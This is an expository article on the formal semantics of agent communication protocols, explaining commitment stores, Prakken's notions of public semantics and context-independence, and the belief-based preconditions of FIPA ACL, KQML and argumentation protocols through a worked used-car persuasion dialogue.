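# Public and private semantics and context-dependence in agent communication protocols

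## Agents, messages and the rules of a protocol

An agent communication protocol is a set of rules for the messages that software agents send to one another. It specifies which messages an agent may send at each point of an exchange and what each message does, for instance that an offer binds the agent that made it. Programmers need such rules wherever programs with different owners interact, as when a buyer's program negotiates with a seller's. Much of the theory concerns whether an outsider who reads every message can tell that an agent has broken the rules. The outsider can see when an agent speaks out of turn. But some protocols also contain rules such as "assert only what you believe", and the outsider can't tell from the messages what an agent believes.

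An agent, in this literature, is a program that chooses its own messages and actions and holds information that others cannot read directly. McBurney and Parsons (2009), in *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation*, define agents by their control over their own execution. An agent can refuse a request, whereas an ordinary software object runs any method that another part of the program invokes on it. Agents often act for separate people or firms, and Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, note that in an open system one may be unable to find out how someone else's agent works internally. An observer is a party that sees the messages but not the agents' internal states, so the messages are its only evidence.

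### The parts of a protocol

A message has two layers. The inner layer is its content, a statement in some logical language, such as "the car has an airbag". The outer layer is the locution, a type of message with a communicative function, such as claim, question, offer or retract. A move is one locution uttered by one agent with specific content, and the dialogue history is the sequence of moves made so far. McBurney and Parsons note that this layering lets agents reuse the same locutions in conversations about entirely different subjects.

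Besides a list of locutions, a protocol needs combination rules, which fix when an agent may, must or must not use each locution. Under one common rule, an agent that has asserted a statement must retract it before asserting its negation. Other rules require an agent to respond. In Fatio, a small argumentation protocol that McBurney and Parsons designed, an agent must reply at once with a justification when another agent questions or challenges its assertion. A protocol may also have rules about turns, though some languages let any agent speak at any time.

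Many moves also change an agent's commitments, which are the things others may publicly hold it to because of what it has said. The protocol determines which moves create commitments and which cancel them. It must also settle what happens when commitments conflict. If an agent asserts a statement and then its negation, the record might keep only the later assertion, or it might keep the earlier one until the agent explicitly retracts it. An offer can still have consequences after an agent withdraws it. *A Mathematical Model of Dialog* (Johnson, McBurney and Parsons, 2005) mentions protocols in which withdrawing an offer incurs a penalty.

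The exchange must also end, usually with an outcome. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) treats a protocol as a function that takes the dialogue history and any background knowledge fixed beforehand, and returns the set of moves allowed next. The dialogue ends when that set is empty. Outcome rules then determine the result, which is a division of resources in a negotiation, a course of action in a deliberation, and a winner and a loser in a persuasion dialogue, where each side tries to persuade the other of its view. The result need not follow from what the participants have conceded by the end, since a court, for example, can convict a suspect who still maintains his innocence.

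An agent chooses among the legal moves using its own strategy, which the protocol does not specify. It can play badly or deviously without breaking any rules.

Researchers disagree about whether a dialogue also has a purpose. Prakken includes one among the elements of a dialogue system, following the idea that an utterance is appropriate if it furthers the goal of the dialogue. McBurney and Parsons answer that only participants have goals. An agent may enter a negotiation to reach a deal, but it may also want to delay one, show that none is possible or gather information about the other side, and it may hide its aim. This seems the safer assumption for agents built by competing firms. Adopting it would change Prakken's framework little, because the framework implements the stated purpose through roles and outcome rules, which an observer can apply without guessing at anyone's aims.

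### What an agent believes and what it has said

Each agent has a belief base and a commitment store. The belief base is the private set of statements that the agent holds. For an agent named Avi, it is written Σ_Avi, and only Avi has access to it. The commitment store, written C_Avi, is the public record of Avi's current commitments, which every participant can read. The two are easy to confuse because both can contain the same statements.

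The commitment store comes from the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin, who wanted a way to hold a speaker to consistency without asking what the speaker really thought. In a passage that McBurney and Parsons quote, he describes the store as "a kind of persona of beliefs; it need not correspond with his real beliefs". Walton, an argumentation theorist, asks whether commitment is a state of mind or something that others infer from what a person says and does, and he attributes the second view to Hamblin. Prakken's formal framework likewise assumes no relation between a participant's commitment store and belief base. His example is an accused man who defends his innocence in court while knowing that he is guilty. The man's commitment store contains "I am innocent" and his belief base contains the opposite, and no rule of the framework treats this as a mistake.

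An agent can also believe many things that it never mentions, and these do not enter the store. Prakken even allows a belief base to be inconsistent, and to change or stay fixed during the dialogue.

"Commitment" has other uses in this field. Hamblin's commitments concern only what a speaker must maintain within the dialogue. Walton and his co-author Erik Krabbe treat commitments as obligations to act, with the duty to defend a claim as a special case. McBurney and Parsons tie them to the world outside the dialogue, so that an offer in a negotiation expresses willingness to trade on its terms. All of these commitments are public. Researchers who study the internals of agents also use the word for an intention that persists over time, which is a private state that an observer cannot see, like a belief.

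### What a semantics is for

A protocol's designers have to decide what its messages mean as well as when agents may send them. Chopra and colleagues give the example of the word "quote", which on a stock exchange may refer to the last trading price or to an offer to sell. An agent that mistakes a reported price for an offer could try to accept an offer that nobody made. In *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, Smith and Cohen similarly complained that KQML, an early agent language, had no precise semantics, so one designer could not be certain of reading a message type as another had intended.

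The first purpose of a semantics is therefore to give a shared understanding to both the agents in the conversation and the people who build them. Those people often did not design the protocol their agents use. Johnson and colleagues add that a semantics lets researchers study and compare protocols formally, and that it should make protocols easy to implement. In their later chapter, McBurney and Parsons also say that it should help separate development teams implement a protocol in the same way.

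These jobs pull towards different kinds of definition. Linguists usually understand semantics as the relation between signs and the things they stand for, and on that view it makes little sense for a language to have several. Logicians relate a formal language to mathematical structures, and they can gain by giving one language more than one such interpretation. Agent protocols are formal languages that programs also use to communicate, so both traditions have a claim on them. Three styles of semantics are common, in a classification that the field took from the theory of programming languages:

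- An *axiomatic* semantics states, for each locution, the conditions that must hold before an agent may utter it and often those that hold afterwards.
- An *operational* semantics treats each locution as an instruction that moves an abstract machine, made up of the agents and their shared dialogue, from one state to another.
- A *denotational* semantics assigns each element of the language a mathematical object, much as possible-worlds models do for the logic of necessity.

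Different styles of semantics suit different purposes. A designer checking whether a conversation can get stuck in a state with no legal move will probably want an operational semantics, since it specifies the states and the transitions between them. A protocol can also have more than one kind of semantics. McBurney and Parsons gave Fatio an axiomatic and an operational semantics, and Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney gave PARMA, a protocol for arguing about what to do, an axiomatic and a denotational one.

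The style of a semantics does not determine whether its rules depend on anything private. McBurney and Parsons call an axiomatic semantics public if all participants can observe every condition, and private if at least one condition describes something internal to an agent. They cite a dialogue game for legal reasoning as a public case and the standard language FIPA ACL as a private one. An operational semantics would also be public if the states of its abstract machine contained only commitment stores and the dialogue history. McBurney and Parsons observe that, in practice, operational semantics typically include assumptions about how the agents make their decisions, which real agents may not satisfy.

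### From speech acts to dialogue games

The idea that a message is an action comes from speech act theory, in which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle classified utterances by what speakers do with them, such as promising or commanding, and asked what must hold for the act to succeed. Calling "foul", for example, changes the state of a game only if the referee does it. In the early 1990s a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, produced the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), whose message types, such as *ask* and *tell*, let agents query one another's knowledge and report on their own. France Télécom developed Arcol in the same period, with fewer message types and a formal semantics stated in terms of beliefs and intentions. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, adopted much of Arcol for its Agent Communication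 Language, FIPA ACL. That language has 22 locutions, or message types, and Johnson and colleagues note that agents may utter them in any order. A conversation of ten moves can therefore take about 27 trillion forms, even without counting differences in content. Designers who wanted tighter rules turned to dialogue games, which philosophers were already studying. Formal disputation goes back to the Middle Ages and earlier, and Hamblin revived it in *Fallacies* (1970). According to seminar notes from McMaster University, he explained errors such as begging the question as violations of the rules of a dialogue. Other philosophers extended his systems, and from the early 1990s, as Prakken recounts in a historical overview of formal argumentation, researchers in artificial intelligence, law and multi-agent systems took them up.

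Protocols for agents built on large language models mostly lack formal semantics. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts two of them with FIPA ACL, which has a formal logical semantics. The Model Context Protocol connects an agent to its tools, and Google's Agent-to-Agent Protocol connects agents to each other. In both, meaning is implicit and depends on how a model interprets the descriptions it receives. Chopra and colleagues call the FIPA approach long outdated, but they also object that current approaches specify meaning only informally. The older protocols remain useful here because their rules are precise enough for us to examine what each one depends on.

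### A used car

Suppose Avi is selling a used car, Bob is thinking of buying it, and they argue about whether it is safe. Let *q* be "the car is safe" and *p* be "it has an airbag", and add the rule "if *p* then *q*". This example simplifies a dialogue that Prakken uses to compare persuasion systems. Prakken's car owner gives the airbag as his reason without stating the general rule, but Avi will state it.

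The two agents can use five locutions. The replies and commitment effects below follow *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, in which Prakken collected them from published systems. The letter φ stands for any statement and S for a set of statements.

| Locution | What the speaker does | Usual replies | Effect on the speaker's commitment store |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim φ | asserts φ | why φ; concede φ; claim not-φ | adds φ |
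| why φ | challenges φ and asks for reasons | φ since S; retract φ | none |
| φ since S | offers S as reasons for φ | why or concede, for any statement in S; a counterargument | adds at least the statements in S |
| concede φ | admits φ | none | adds φ |
| retract φ | withdraws φ | none | removes φ |

Both commitment stores start empty. Avi claims *q*, so his store, C_Avi, becomes {*q*}. Bob asks why *q*, which commits him to nothing. Avi replies with *q* since {*p*, if *p* then *q*}, and his store grows to {*q*, *p*, if *p* then *q*}. If Bob then concedes *p*, "if *p* then *q*" and *q*, in that order, his store holds the same three statements. In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, where the participants' points of view and commitments alone decide the outcome, the dialogue ends there and Avi wins. If Avi had instead retracted *q* when Bob challenged it, neither agent would be committed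 to *q* and Bob would have won.

Bob could also concede that the car has an airbag but still deny that it is safe, as the doubter does in Prakken's original. The doubter cites newspaper reports of airbags that expand without cause, and then the car's high top speed. The owner retracts his claim that the car is safe but remains committed to the claim that it has an airbag, since a retraction removes only the retracted statement from his commitments.

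Suppose first that Avi's beliefs, Σ_Avi, are {*p*, if *p* then *q*}. He believes that the car has an airbag and that an airbag makes it safe, so *q* follows. Now suppose that Σ_Avi is only {if *p* then *q*}, so Avi has no view on whether the car has an airbag. He is not lying in the ordinary sense, because he does not think that *p* is false, but he is asserting something he does not believe. A sincerity condition (a rule that an agent may assert only what it believes) forbids that too.

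Both versions of Avi can make the same moves, and the commitment stores then match at every step. Bob could check for the airbag, but that would test whether *p* is true, not whether Avi believed it when he said it, since an Avi who was guessing may have guessed right. If the protocol's rules concern only the dialogue history, neither Avi has broken any of them. If the protocol includes a sincerity condition, the second Avi has broken it, but an observer with a complete record of the messages cannot tell him from the first.

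## The three properties defined

The two versions of Avi say the same things and differ only in what they believe, so a protocol can treat them differently only if one of its rules depends on beliefs. A protocol has a *public semantics* if its legal moves never depend on any agent's beliefs. In an intermediate case, the legal moves depend on one agent's beliefs but not the other's. A protocol is *context-independent* if neither the legal moves nor the outcome depends on the background knowledge that the agents must accept from the start.

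### Prakken's definitions

In his 2006 review of persuasion systems, Prakken defines a protocol as a function:

P : Pow(L_t) × D → Pow(L_c)

Here L_t is the topic language, in which agents express the contents of their moves, and L_c is the communication language, which contains the locutions together with those contents. Pow(L_t) is the set of all subsets of L_t. P therefore takes a context K and a dialogue history d and returns the set of moves that are legal next. K is a set of statements that Prakken assumes to be consistent and fixed throughout the dialogue, and d belongs to D, the set of legal finite dialogues.

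Prakken requires that a history d followed by a move m belongs to D exactly when d belongs to D and m is one of the moves that P allows after d. Every history in D therefore starts from the empty dialogue and grows by one legal move at a time.

Two further functions give the result of a persuasion dialogue, w for the winners and l for the losers. Both take a history, a context and a topic t, which is the statement in dispute. Prakken can then define the two properties. For a public semantics, the legal moves must be "always independent from the agents' belief bases". For context-independence, both the legal moves and the outcome must be "always independent of the context", which he spells out as three equations that must hold for all K, d and t:

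- P(K, d) = P(∅, d)
- w(d, K, t) = w(d, ∅, t)
- l(d, K, t) = l(d, ∅, t)

The symbol ∅ stands for the empty set, so each equation compares a context with having no background knowledge at all.

Prakken's 2009 chapter uses nearly the same wording but applies both definitions to every type of dialogue, including negotiations, which may have no winner. It replaces w and l with a single outcome function O, so the last two equations become O(K, d) = O(∅, d).

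### Beliefs as inputs

P is best read as defined relative to the agents' belief bases, so that P may differ for agents with different beliefs. Prakken lists the belief bases among the elements of a dialogue system, but not among the inputs to P. Taken literally, this would give every protocol a public semantics, since a function can't vary with something it doesn't take as input. Prakken clearly doesn't intend that, since he says, for example, that a persuasion protocol published by Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud in 2003 has no public semantics because its rules refer to the agents' belief bases.

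It is easier to work with this idea if the beliefs are explicit inputs:

P(K, d, Σ_Avi, Σ_Bob)

This version of the function is meant for explanation and does not come from Prakken. It returns the legal moves after history d, given the context and each agent's beliefs at that point. Each property is then a claim about which inputs can change the result.

**Public semantics.** For every K and d, and for any belief bases whatever,

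P(K, d, Σ_Avi, Σ_Bob) = P(K, d, Σ_Avi′, Σ_Bob′)

where the primes mark a second, possibly different, pair of belief bases. It is enough to vary one base at a time. If changing Σ_Avi never matters and changing Σ_Bob never matters, then changing both can't matter either, because one can change them in turn.

**Dependence on one agent's knowledge.** The legal moves depend on Avi's beliefs but not Bob's if changing Σ_Avi changes the legal moves for at least one combination of the other inputs, and changing Σ_Bob never does. This case does not seem to have an established name, but "one-sided dependence" describes it. Prakken's definition does not distinguish it from dependence on both agents' beliefs, since a protocol that depends on either belief base lacks a public semantics.

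A protocol is **context-independent** if, for every d and all belief bases, any two contexts K and K′ give the same legal moves and the same outcome. Prakken compares each context only with the empty one, which is equivalent because if K and K′ both give the same result as ∅, they agree with each other.

The history stays fixed in all of these comparisons. Avi's beliefs normally influence what he says, which affects which moves are legal later, but the semantics can still be public. The test is whether two agents who have said exactly the same things, but believe different things, may say the same things next.

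We only need to compare the two versions of Avi on histories that are legal for both. Both versions start from the empty dialogue, so any difference in their legal moves must first appear after a history that either could have produced.

The list of inputs omits the commitment stores because the history already determines them. Prakken requires each change in an agent's commitments to depend only on the latest move and on the commitments just before it. A rule about legal moves can therefore refer to commitments without making the protocol depend on beliefs. For instance, Walton and Krabbe's persuasion system prevents a speaker from challenging his own commitments, and that rule alone is compatible with a public semantics. But Prakken judges that the system as a whole lacks a public semantics, because it also gives each participant "dark-side" commitments, which are hidden, often even from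 the participant himself. These are not strictly a belief base, but Prakken thinks they resemble one, and he evidently takes his definition to cover such hidden states too.

### The car dialogue under four rules

Return to the point at which Avi has claimed *q*, "the car is safe", and Bob has asked why. Avi can now retract *q* or argue for it. To keep things small, consider a single argument, *q* since {*p*, if *p* then *q*}, where *p* is "it has an airbag". Call this the airbag argument. Whether Avi may use it, and how Bob may respond, depends on the protocol. Here are four possible rules, each of which belongs to a separate protocol:

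- *The any-argument rule*: Avi may give any argument for *q*.
- *The belief rule*: Avi may give an argument only if he believes all its premises.
- *The context rule*: Avi may give an argument only if its premises are consistent with K.
- *The concession rule*: Avi may give any argument, but Bob may concede *q* only if he cannot construct an argument for not-*q* from his own beliefs.

The concession rule restricts Bob, so its effect shows one move later, after Avi has given the airbag argument. All four protocols use the outcome rule of pure persuasion.

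In the starting case, Σ_Avi is {*p*, if *p* then *q*}, while Σ_Bob and K are empty. Three variants each change one of these inputs. The first removes *p* from Σ_Avi, so Avi has no view about the airbag. The second gives Bob two beliefs, *r* ("newspapers have reported airbags that expand without cause") and "if *r* then not-*q*". The third adds not-*p* to K, perhaps because both sides agreed beforehand to accept the manufacturer's specification, which lists no airbag.

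| Rule and move | Starting case | Σ_Avi loses *p* | Σ_Bob gains *r* and "if *r* then not-*q*" | K gains not-*p* | Legality depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-argument rule: Avi gives the airbag argument | legal | legal | legal | legal | the history alone |
| Belief rule: Avi gives the airbag argument | legal | illegal | legal | legal | the history and Σ_Avi |
| Context rule: Avi gives the airbag argument | legal | legal | legal | illegal | the history and K |
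| Concession rule: Bob concedes *q* | legal | legal | illegal | legal | the history and Σ_Bob |

Under the any-argument rule, P returns the same set, consisting of the airbag argument and the retraction, for both versions of Avi. Even the Avi who doesn't know whether the car has an airbag may cite one. Published protocols with a public semantics behave the same way. In one of Prakken's worked examples, an agent makes a legal move that relies on a premise absent from its own belief base.

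The belief rule is a sincerity condition for arguments. If Avi believes *p*, he can make either move. If he doesn't, P returns only the retraction, and in pure persuasion he loses as soon as he makes it. Bob's beliefs have no effect. Under the concession rule, only Bob's beliefs matter. If he believes the newspaper reports, he can still challenge the premises or state his counterargument, but he can't concede.

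The context rule does not depend on sincerity. Once K contains not-*p*, Avi may not give the airbag argument, even if he firmly believes that the car has an airbag. If K is empty, he may give it even if he believes none of it.

A changed entry in the table proves that a protocol depends on an input, but proving independence requires examining the rules themselves. If Avi merely started to believe *r* as well, for example, the belief rule would leave his legal moves unchanged, and a tester who tried only that change would miss the dependence. Modgil's *Towards a General Framework for Dialogues that Accommodate Reasoning About Preferences* examines the rules of a persuasion protocol and concludes that it has a public semantics because the conditions for a legal reply don't refer to the agents' beliefs. Prakken's definition is less strict, since it allows a rule to mention beliefs if they make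 no difference to what is legal, such as a rule that Avi may give an argument whether or not he believes its premises.

The belief rule applies only to Avi. If it applied to both agents, the legal moves would depend on Σ_Avi when Avi speaks and on Σ_Bob when Bob speaks. The protocol as a whole would then depend on both belief bases, but each agent could still work out its own legal moves, because only the speaker's belief base would matter at any one turn. If the rule were instead that Avi may tell Bob only things that Bob does not already believe, the dependence would again be one-sided, but Avi could not work out his own legal moves, because they would depend on Σ_Bob, which he cannot read.

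If the protocol does not contain the belief rule, Avi's programmer can still build it into his strategy. Avi then makes the same moves as before, but the protocol keeps its public semantics because another agent could legally behave differently. Prakken describes a dispute over where such restrictions belong. Some researchers think a protocol should enforce only the coherence of the dialogue, which leaves the restrictions to whoever designs the agent. Others want it to enforce the rationality of the agents too, which requires rules that refer to belief bases.

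### Beliefs and context vary independently

Neither property implies the other. A protocol with the belief rule is context-independent but not public, and one with the context rule is public but not context-independent. A protocol with the any-argument rule has both properties. A protocol that combines the belief rule and the context rule, so that Avi may use only premises that he believes and that are consistent with K, has neither.

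Published systems differ in these properties. According to Prakken, neither the protocol of Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud nor his own 2005 framework has a context, and only the first depends on the agents' beliefs. Gordon's Pleadings Game, a model of civil pleading in Anglo-American law, does not refer to beliefs, but the parties begin with a shared background theory. If no issues remain for trial, the plaintiff wins when his main claim follows from the theory as it stands at the end.

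The Pleadings Game does not fit the definition perfectly, because K has to stay the same throughout a dialogue and Gordon's theory grows whenever one party concedes something to the other. But we can treat the concessions as part of the history and the parties' starting theory as K. Two pleadings with identical moves could then have different winners because they began from different theories, so the game depends on context at least through its outcome.

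A single rule can also make beliefs and context interact. Suppose Avi may use any premise that he believes or that K contains. If K is empty, removing *p* from Σ_Avi makes the airbag argument illegal. If K contains *p*, the same change makes no difference, since Avi can take the premise from the context. Someone who tested the protocol only with *p* in K could conclude that Avi's beliefs about the airbag don't matter. The invariance tests therefore have to hold for every value of the other inputs.

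### Visibility, determinism and memory

Whether a protocol has a public semantics depends on whether the agents' beliefs affect which moves are legal, not on who can read the messages. Suppose that Avi and Bob post every message on an open website. Under the belief rule, Avi's legal moves still depend on Σ_Avi, so the protocol has no public semantics. If they encrypt every message instead, the protocol still has a public semantics under the any-argument rule, because beliefs make no difference to what is legal. Publishing the beliefs would not give the protocol a public semantics under the belief rule either. If Avi put all of Σ_Avi online, anyone could check whether he was obeying the rule, but a different Σ_Avi would still give him different legal moves. This dependence matters mostly because belief bases are usually secret.

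Determinism is about how many moves P returns. Prakken calls a protocol *fully deterministic* if it never allows more than one move, and *deterministic in L_c* if the moves it allows at any point differ only in their content, so that an agent might be able to choose among arguments but not between arguing and retracting. A protocol can be deterministic in this second sense and still depend on beliefs. In the protocol of Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, an agent that hears a claim must concede it if a policy called its acceptance attitude allows. If not, it must claim the opposite if its assertion attitude allows, and otherwise it must challenge the claim. Both attitudes are standards for what the agent can support by argument, partly from its own beliefs. Only one type of move is legal at each point, but the agent's beliefs help determine which. Prakken therefore classifies the protocol as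 deterministic in L_c and as lacking a public semantics. The any-argument rule lets Avi choose between arguing and retracting, so it is not deterministic in either sense, but his beliefs do not affect which choices he has.

A context-independent protocol can still depend on the whole conversation. In everyday English the context of a remark includes what came before it, but in Prakken's definitions earlier remarks belong to d, not K. Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, defines a protocol as a function of the history alone. Each move after the first has a target, which may be any earlier move by the other player. A player may not make the same reply to the same target twice, so if Bob has asked why *q*, he can't ask it again in response to the same claim twenty moves later. If he concedes that the car has an airbag, he can't afterwards challenge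 that premise of the same argument, but he may still challenge the other premise, that an airbag makes the car safe. Applying these rules requires a record of the dialogue, but no context or information about beliefs.

Conversely, a rule with a very short memory can depend on beliefs or on context. When Bob asks why *q*, the belief rule uses only his question from the history, but it also depends on Σ_Avi. An example of dependence on context is an argument game, described by Prakken, in which two players exchange only arguments. The opponent must answer the previous move with a counterargument at least as strong as the argument it attacks. This rule does not depend on anything before the previous move. But in the usual version of such games, the players construct their arguments from a theory given in advance, so a different theory changes what the opponent may say. The proponent's rule has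 a longer memory, since he may not repeat his earlier arguments.

### Private outcomes and private effects

Prakken's definition of context-independence covers both the legal moves and the outcome, but his definition of public semantics covers only the legal moves. A protocol can therefore have a public semantics in his sense even if its outcome depends on what someone believes.

Suppose that the any-argument rule governs the car dialogue, but Avi wins if Bob believes at the end that the car is safe. This outcome rule is natural because persuasion aims to change someone's mind. Now imagine two Bobs who both concede *q*, one because he has come to believe it and the other because he is tired of arguing. They have made the same moves, and the same moves were legal for both, but Avi wins only against the Bob who believes him. P is therefore invariant in both belief bases, while the outcome function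 depends on Σ_Bob. Pure persuasion avoids this dependence by using the concession to decide the outcome, but it then counts the tired Bob as persuaded.

A dispute decided by a third party, such as a criminal trial, raises the same problem. If a defendant lost whenever the judge believed him guilty, the outcome would depend on a private state, even if the rules about who may say what were public. Requiring the judge to announce a verdict removes this dependence, because the announcement is itself a move and the outcome is again a function of the history.

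Modgil's framework keeps the outcome public without relying on concessions. Agents may draw on private beliefs when they construct arguments, but only the arguments they state enter the commitment stores and can affect the result. A premise leaves the stores when someone challenges it and returns once its speaker has argued for it. The proponent wins if the stores together yield an argument for the opening claim that survives the attacks on it. Anyone with the full record of messages could compute the winner.

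The effects of a move can also be private. For example, claiming a statement might commit the speaker to it only if he believes it. Prakken's framework excludes this rule, since it lets commitments change only in response to the latest move and the commitments just before it, but a designer could still write one. A protocol with this rule would pass Prakken's test if none of its rules about legal moves referred to commitments, because the legal moves would then be the same for every belief base. It would fail McBurney and Parsons's test for an axiomatic semantics, which requires every condition to be observable, including any that describe what holds after an utterance. A protocol's semantics can therefore be public in Prakken's sense and private in the broader sense that at least one of its rules depends on an agent's mental state.

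A private effect can also change which moves are legal. Suppose we keep the rule that a claim commits only a speaker who believes it, and add that Bob may challenge a statement only if Avi is committed to it. Avi claims *q*. If his beliefs are {*p*, if *p* then *q*}, then *q* follows from them, so the claim commits him and Bob may ask why. If his beliefs are only {if *p* then *q*}, the claim does not commit him and Bob may not ask. The legal moves now depend on Σ_Avi, so the protocol no longer has public semantics, even though no rule about legal moves mentions beliefs. Establishing that a protocol is public therefore requires checking its effect rules as well.

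## Rules that consult the beliefs of one agent or of both

The FIPA ACL definition of inform, the message type for passing on facts, mentions the receiver's beliefs, but whether an agent may send the message depends only on the sender's beliefs. In other published protocols, the rules depend on both agents' beliefs, or on those of whichever agent is about to move.

### Passing on a fact in FIPA ACL

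FIPA (2000) gives every message type a *feasibility precondition*, which must hold for an agent to send it, and a *rational effect*, which is the result that would give an agent a reason to send it. When agent i informs agent j that φ, these are:

- Feasibility precondition: B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
- Rational effect: B_j φ

The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". The letters describe states of mind:

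- B_i φ means that i believes φ.
- U_i φ means that i is uncertain about φ but thinks it more likely than not-φ.
- Bif_i φ means that i either believes φ or believes not-φ, so it has made up its mind.
- Uif_i φ means that either U_i φ or U_i not-φ holds, so i leans one way without being sure.

Suppose Avi wants to inform Bob that the car has an airbag (*p*). Avi must believe *p*, which is a sincerity condition, and must not believe that Bob already has a view about *p*, whether firm or tentative. The second condition mentions Bob's beliefs only inside the operator B_Avi, so it is a condition on what Avi thinks about Bob. FIPA notes that the sender does not have to find out what the receiver knows.

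The legality of an inform depends on Σ_Avi, which includes Avi's beliefs about Bob, and not on Σ_Bob. If Avi believes *p* and has no idea what Bob thinks, he may send the message whether Bob believes *p*, disbelieves it or has never considered it. If Avi wrongly thinks that Bob already knows about the airbag, he must not send it, even though Bob would learn something. Avi can always tell whether he meets the precondition, because FIPA's logic assumes that agents know what they do and don't believe.

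The rational effect is that Bob comes to believe *p*. But this isn't a condition for sending the message, and FIPA warns that the sender cannot assume it will happen. Whether Bob believes Avi depends on how much he trusts Avi to be sincere and reliable.

FIPA provides two more message types, confirm and disconfirm, for a sender that does have an opinion about the receiver's beliefs. If Avi believes *p*, he has the following options.

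| What Avi believes about Bob | How Avi may tell Bob that *p* |
|---|---|
| Bob has no view on *p*, or Avi does not know whether he has one | inform *p* |
| Bob leans towards *p* but is not sure | confirm *p* |
| Bob believes not-*p* or leans towards it | disconfirm not-*p* |
| Bob already believes *p* | no message available |
| Bob has a firm view, but Avi does not know which | no message available |

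The last row follows from the formulas but seems unintended. FIPA includes the clause about the receiver because it makes no sense to tell others what they already know. In this case, Bob may be wrong about the airbag, yet Avi can't use any of the three message types to correct him.

FIPA's other preconditions also concern the sender's state of mind. An agent may ask whether φ is true only if it has no view on φ and does not believe that the other agent already intends to tell it, so a teacher who knew the answer could not use this message to test a pupil. When an agent requests an action that has preconditions, such as sending an inform, it has to meet only the part of those preconditions that concerns its own attitudes.

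### Conditions on both parties in KQML

Labrou and Finin, in *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, supplied the formal semantics that KQML had lacked. Its counterpart to inform is *tell*, and their definition sets a condition for each party. When A tells B that X, the conditions are:

- For the sender: BEL(A, X) ∧ KNOW(A, WANT(B, KNOW(B, S)))
- For the receiver: INT(B, KNOW(B, S))

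BEL(A, X) means that X is true for A, or that A can prove it. WANT expresses a desire, and INT expresses an intention that commits the agent to a course of action. KNOW applies only to facts about agents' states, and an agent can know another agent's state only if a message has told it. S stands for whether A believes X. (The published definition prints B's belief here, but this looks like a slip, since the corresponding question asks what the answering agent believes.)

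In words, Avi may tell Bob that *q*, "the car is safe", if Avi believes *q* and knows that Bob wants to know whether he does. Bob must also intend to find out.

Earlier messages normally establish most of the conditions for *tell*. Avi first advertises that he will process Bob's question about *q*, which requires nothing of Bob. Bob may then ask if he wants to know whether Avi believes *q* and he knows that Avi intends to process the question. Once he has asked, Bob intends to find out and Avi knows that Bob wants to know. The only condition left is that Avi believes *q*. An observer can see whether Bob asked, so the dialogue history contains evidence about many of the conditions that appear to concern the agents' minds.

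However, Bob can lose interest after he asks his question and before the answer arrives. Avi then still meets his own condition, but Bob no longer meets his.

It is less clear whether this makes Avi's message illegal. Labrou and Finin say the receiver's precondition must hold for the receiver to accept the message and process it successfully. If it fails, they expect the reply to be *error* or *sorry*, which in KQML means that the agent has no answer to give. The legality of *tell* depends on both agents' mental states if a legal move must satisfy every precondition, but on Avi's alone if Bob's precondition determines only whether the message succeeds. In both cases the semantics is private in the broad sense.

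The definition also prevents agents from volunteering information. Labrou and Finin acknowledge this in *Towards a standard for an Agent Communication Language* and suggest adding a message type, *proactive-tell*, which requires only that the sender believe what it says. Whether an agent may send it would depend only on the sender's beliefs, as with FIPA's inform, but it would be more permissive than inform because Avi could also tell Bob things that Avi thinks Bob already knows.

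### Attitudes to asserting and accepting

The rule "assert only what you believe" is hard to apply when an agent's beliefs conflict. In *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues* (2003), Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud replace it with tests based on arguments. An argument for φ is a consistent set of statements, all of which are needed, from which φ follows. An agent builds arguments from its own belief base, which may be inconsistent, and from its partner's commitment store.

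The beliefs are divided into numbered layers, with the firmest in layer 1. An argument is only as strong as its weakest premise. One argument undercuts another if its conclusion negates one of the other's premises. The undercut argument may still survive if it is stronger than the undercutter or if a further argument defeats the undercutter.

The set of *acceptable* arguments starts with every argument that has no undercutters or is stronger than all of them. It then grows to include the arguments that its members defend, until there are none left to add.

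Each agent has an assertion attitude, which governs what it may claim, and an acceptance attitude, which governs which of its partner's claims it may accept. The same three tests define both:

| The agent needs | Assertion attitude | Acceptance attitude |
|---|---|---|
| an argument for φ | confident | credulous |
| an argument for φ, and no stronger argument for not-φ | careful | cautious |
| an acceptable argument for φ | thoughtful | skeptical |

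For an example of how these differ, let *f* be "the airbag is faulty", and suppose that Avi has four beliefs:

- Layer 1: not-*f*, because a mechanic inspected the airbag.
- Layer 2: *f*, because a newspaper reported a fault in this model, and "if *f* then not-*q*".
- Layer 3: *q*, because the car has always seemed safe to him.

His attitude determines which claims he may make:

| Avi's assertion attitude | *q* | not-*q* | *f* | not-*f* |
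|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Careful | no | yes | no | yes |
| Thoughtful | yes | no | no | yes |

If Avi is confident, he may claim any statement in the table, because he has an argument for each one. His belief in *q* supports *q*, and *f* and "if *f* then not-*q*" together support not-*q*.

If Avi is careful, he compares the two arguments. The argument for *q* depends on a belief in layer 3, while the argument for not-*q* depends only on beliefs in layer 2, so he may claim only not-*q*.

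If Avi is thoughtful, he also checks the premises. The only argument against *q* is the one for not-*q*, which requires *f*. His firmer belief in not-*f* undercuts and defeats that argument, so *q* is acceptable and not-*q* isn't.

A careful Avi and a thoughtful Avi with identical beliefs therefore give opposite answers about whether the car is safe. Careful and thoughtful agents can each make claims that the other can't, and a confident agent can make all of them, so the careful attitude is not a compromise between the confident and thoughtful attitudes. *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2002) did not include the careful attitude.

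The careful attitude also lets Avi say that the car is unsafe but, oddly, not claim *f*, the fault on which his argument depends. If Bob challenges him, he has to state *f* anyway. Parsons and colleagues prove that an agent with any of the three attitudes can always answer a challenge, because it never makes a claim without an argument. So the careful test evidently doesn't apply again to each premise the agent states in reply.

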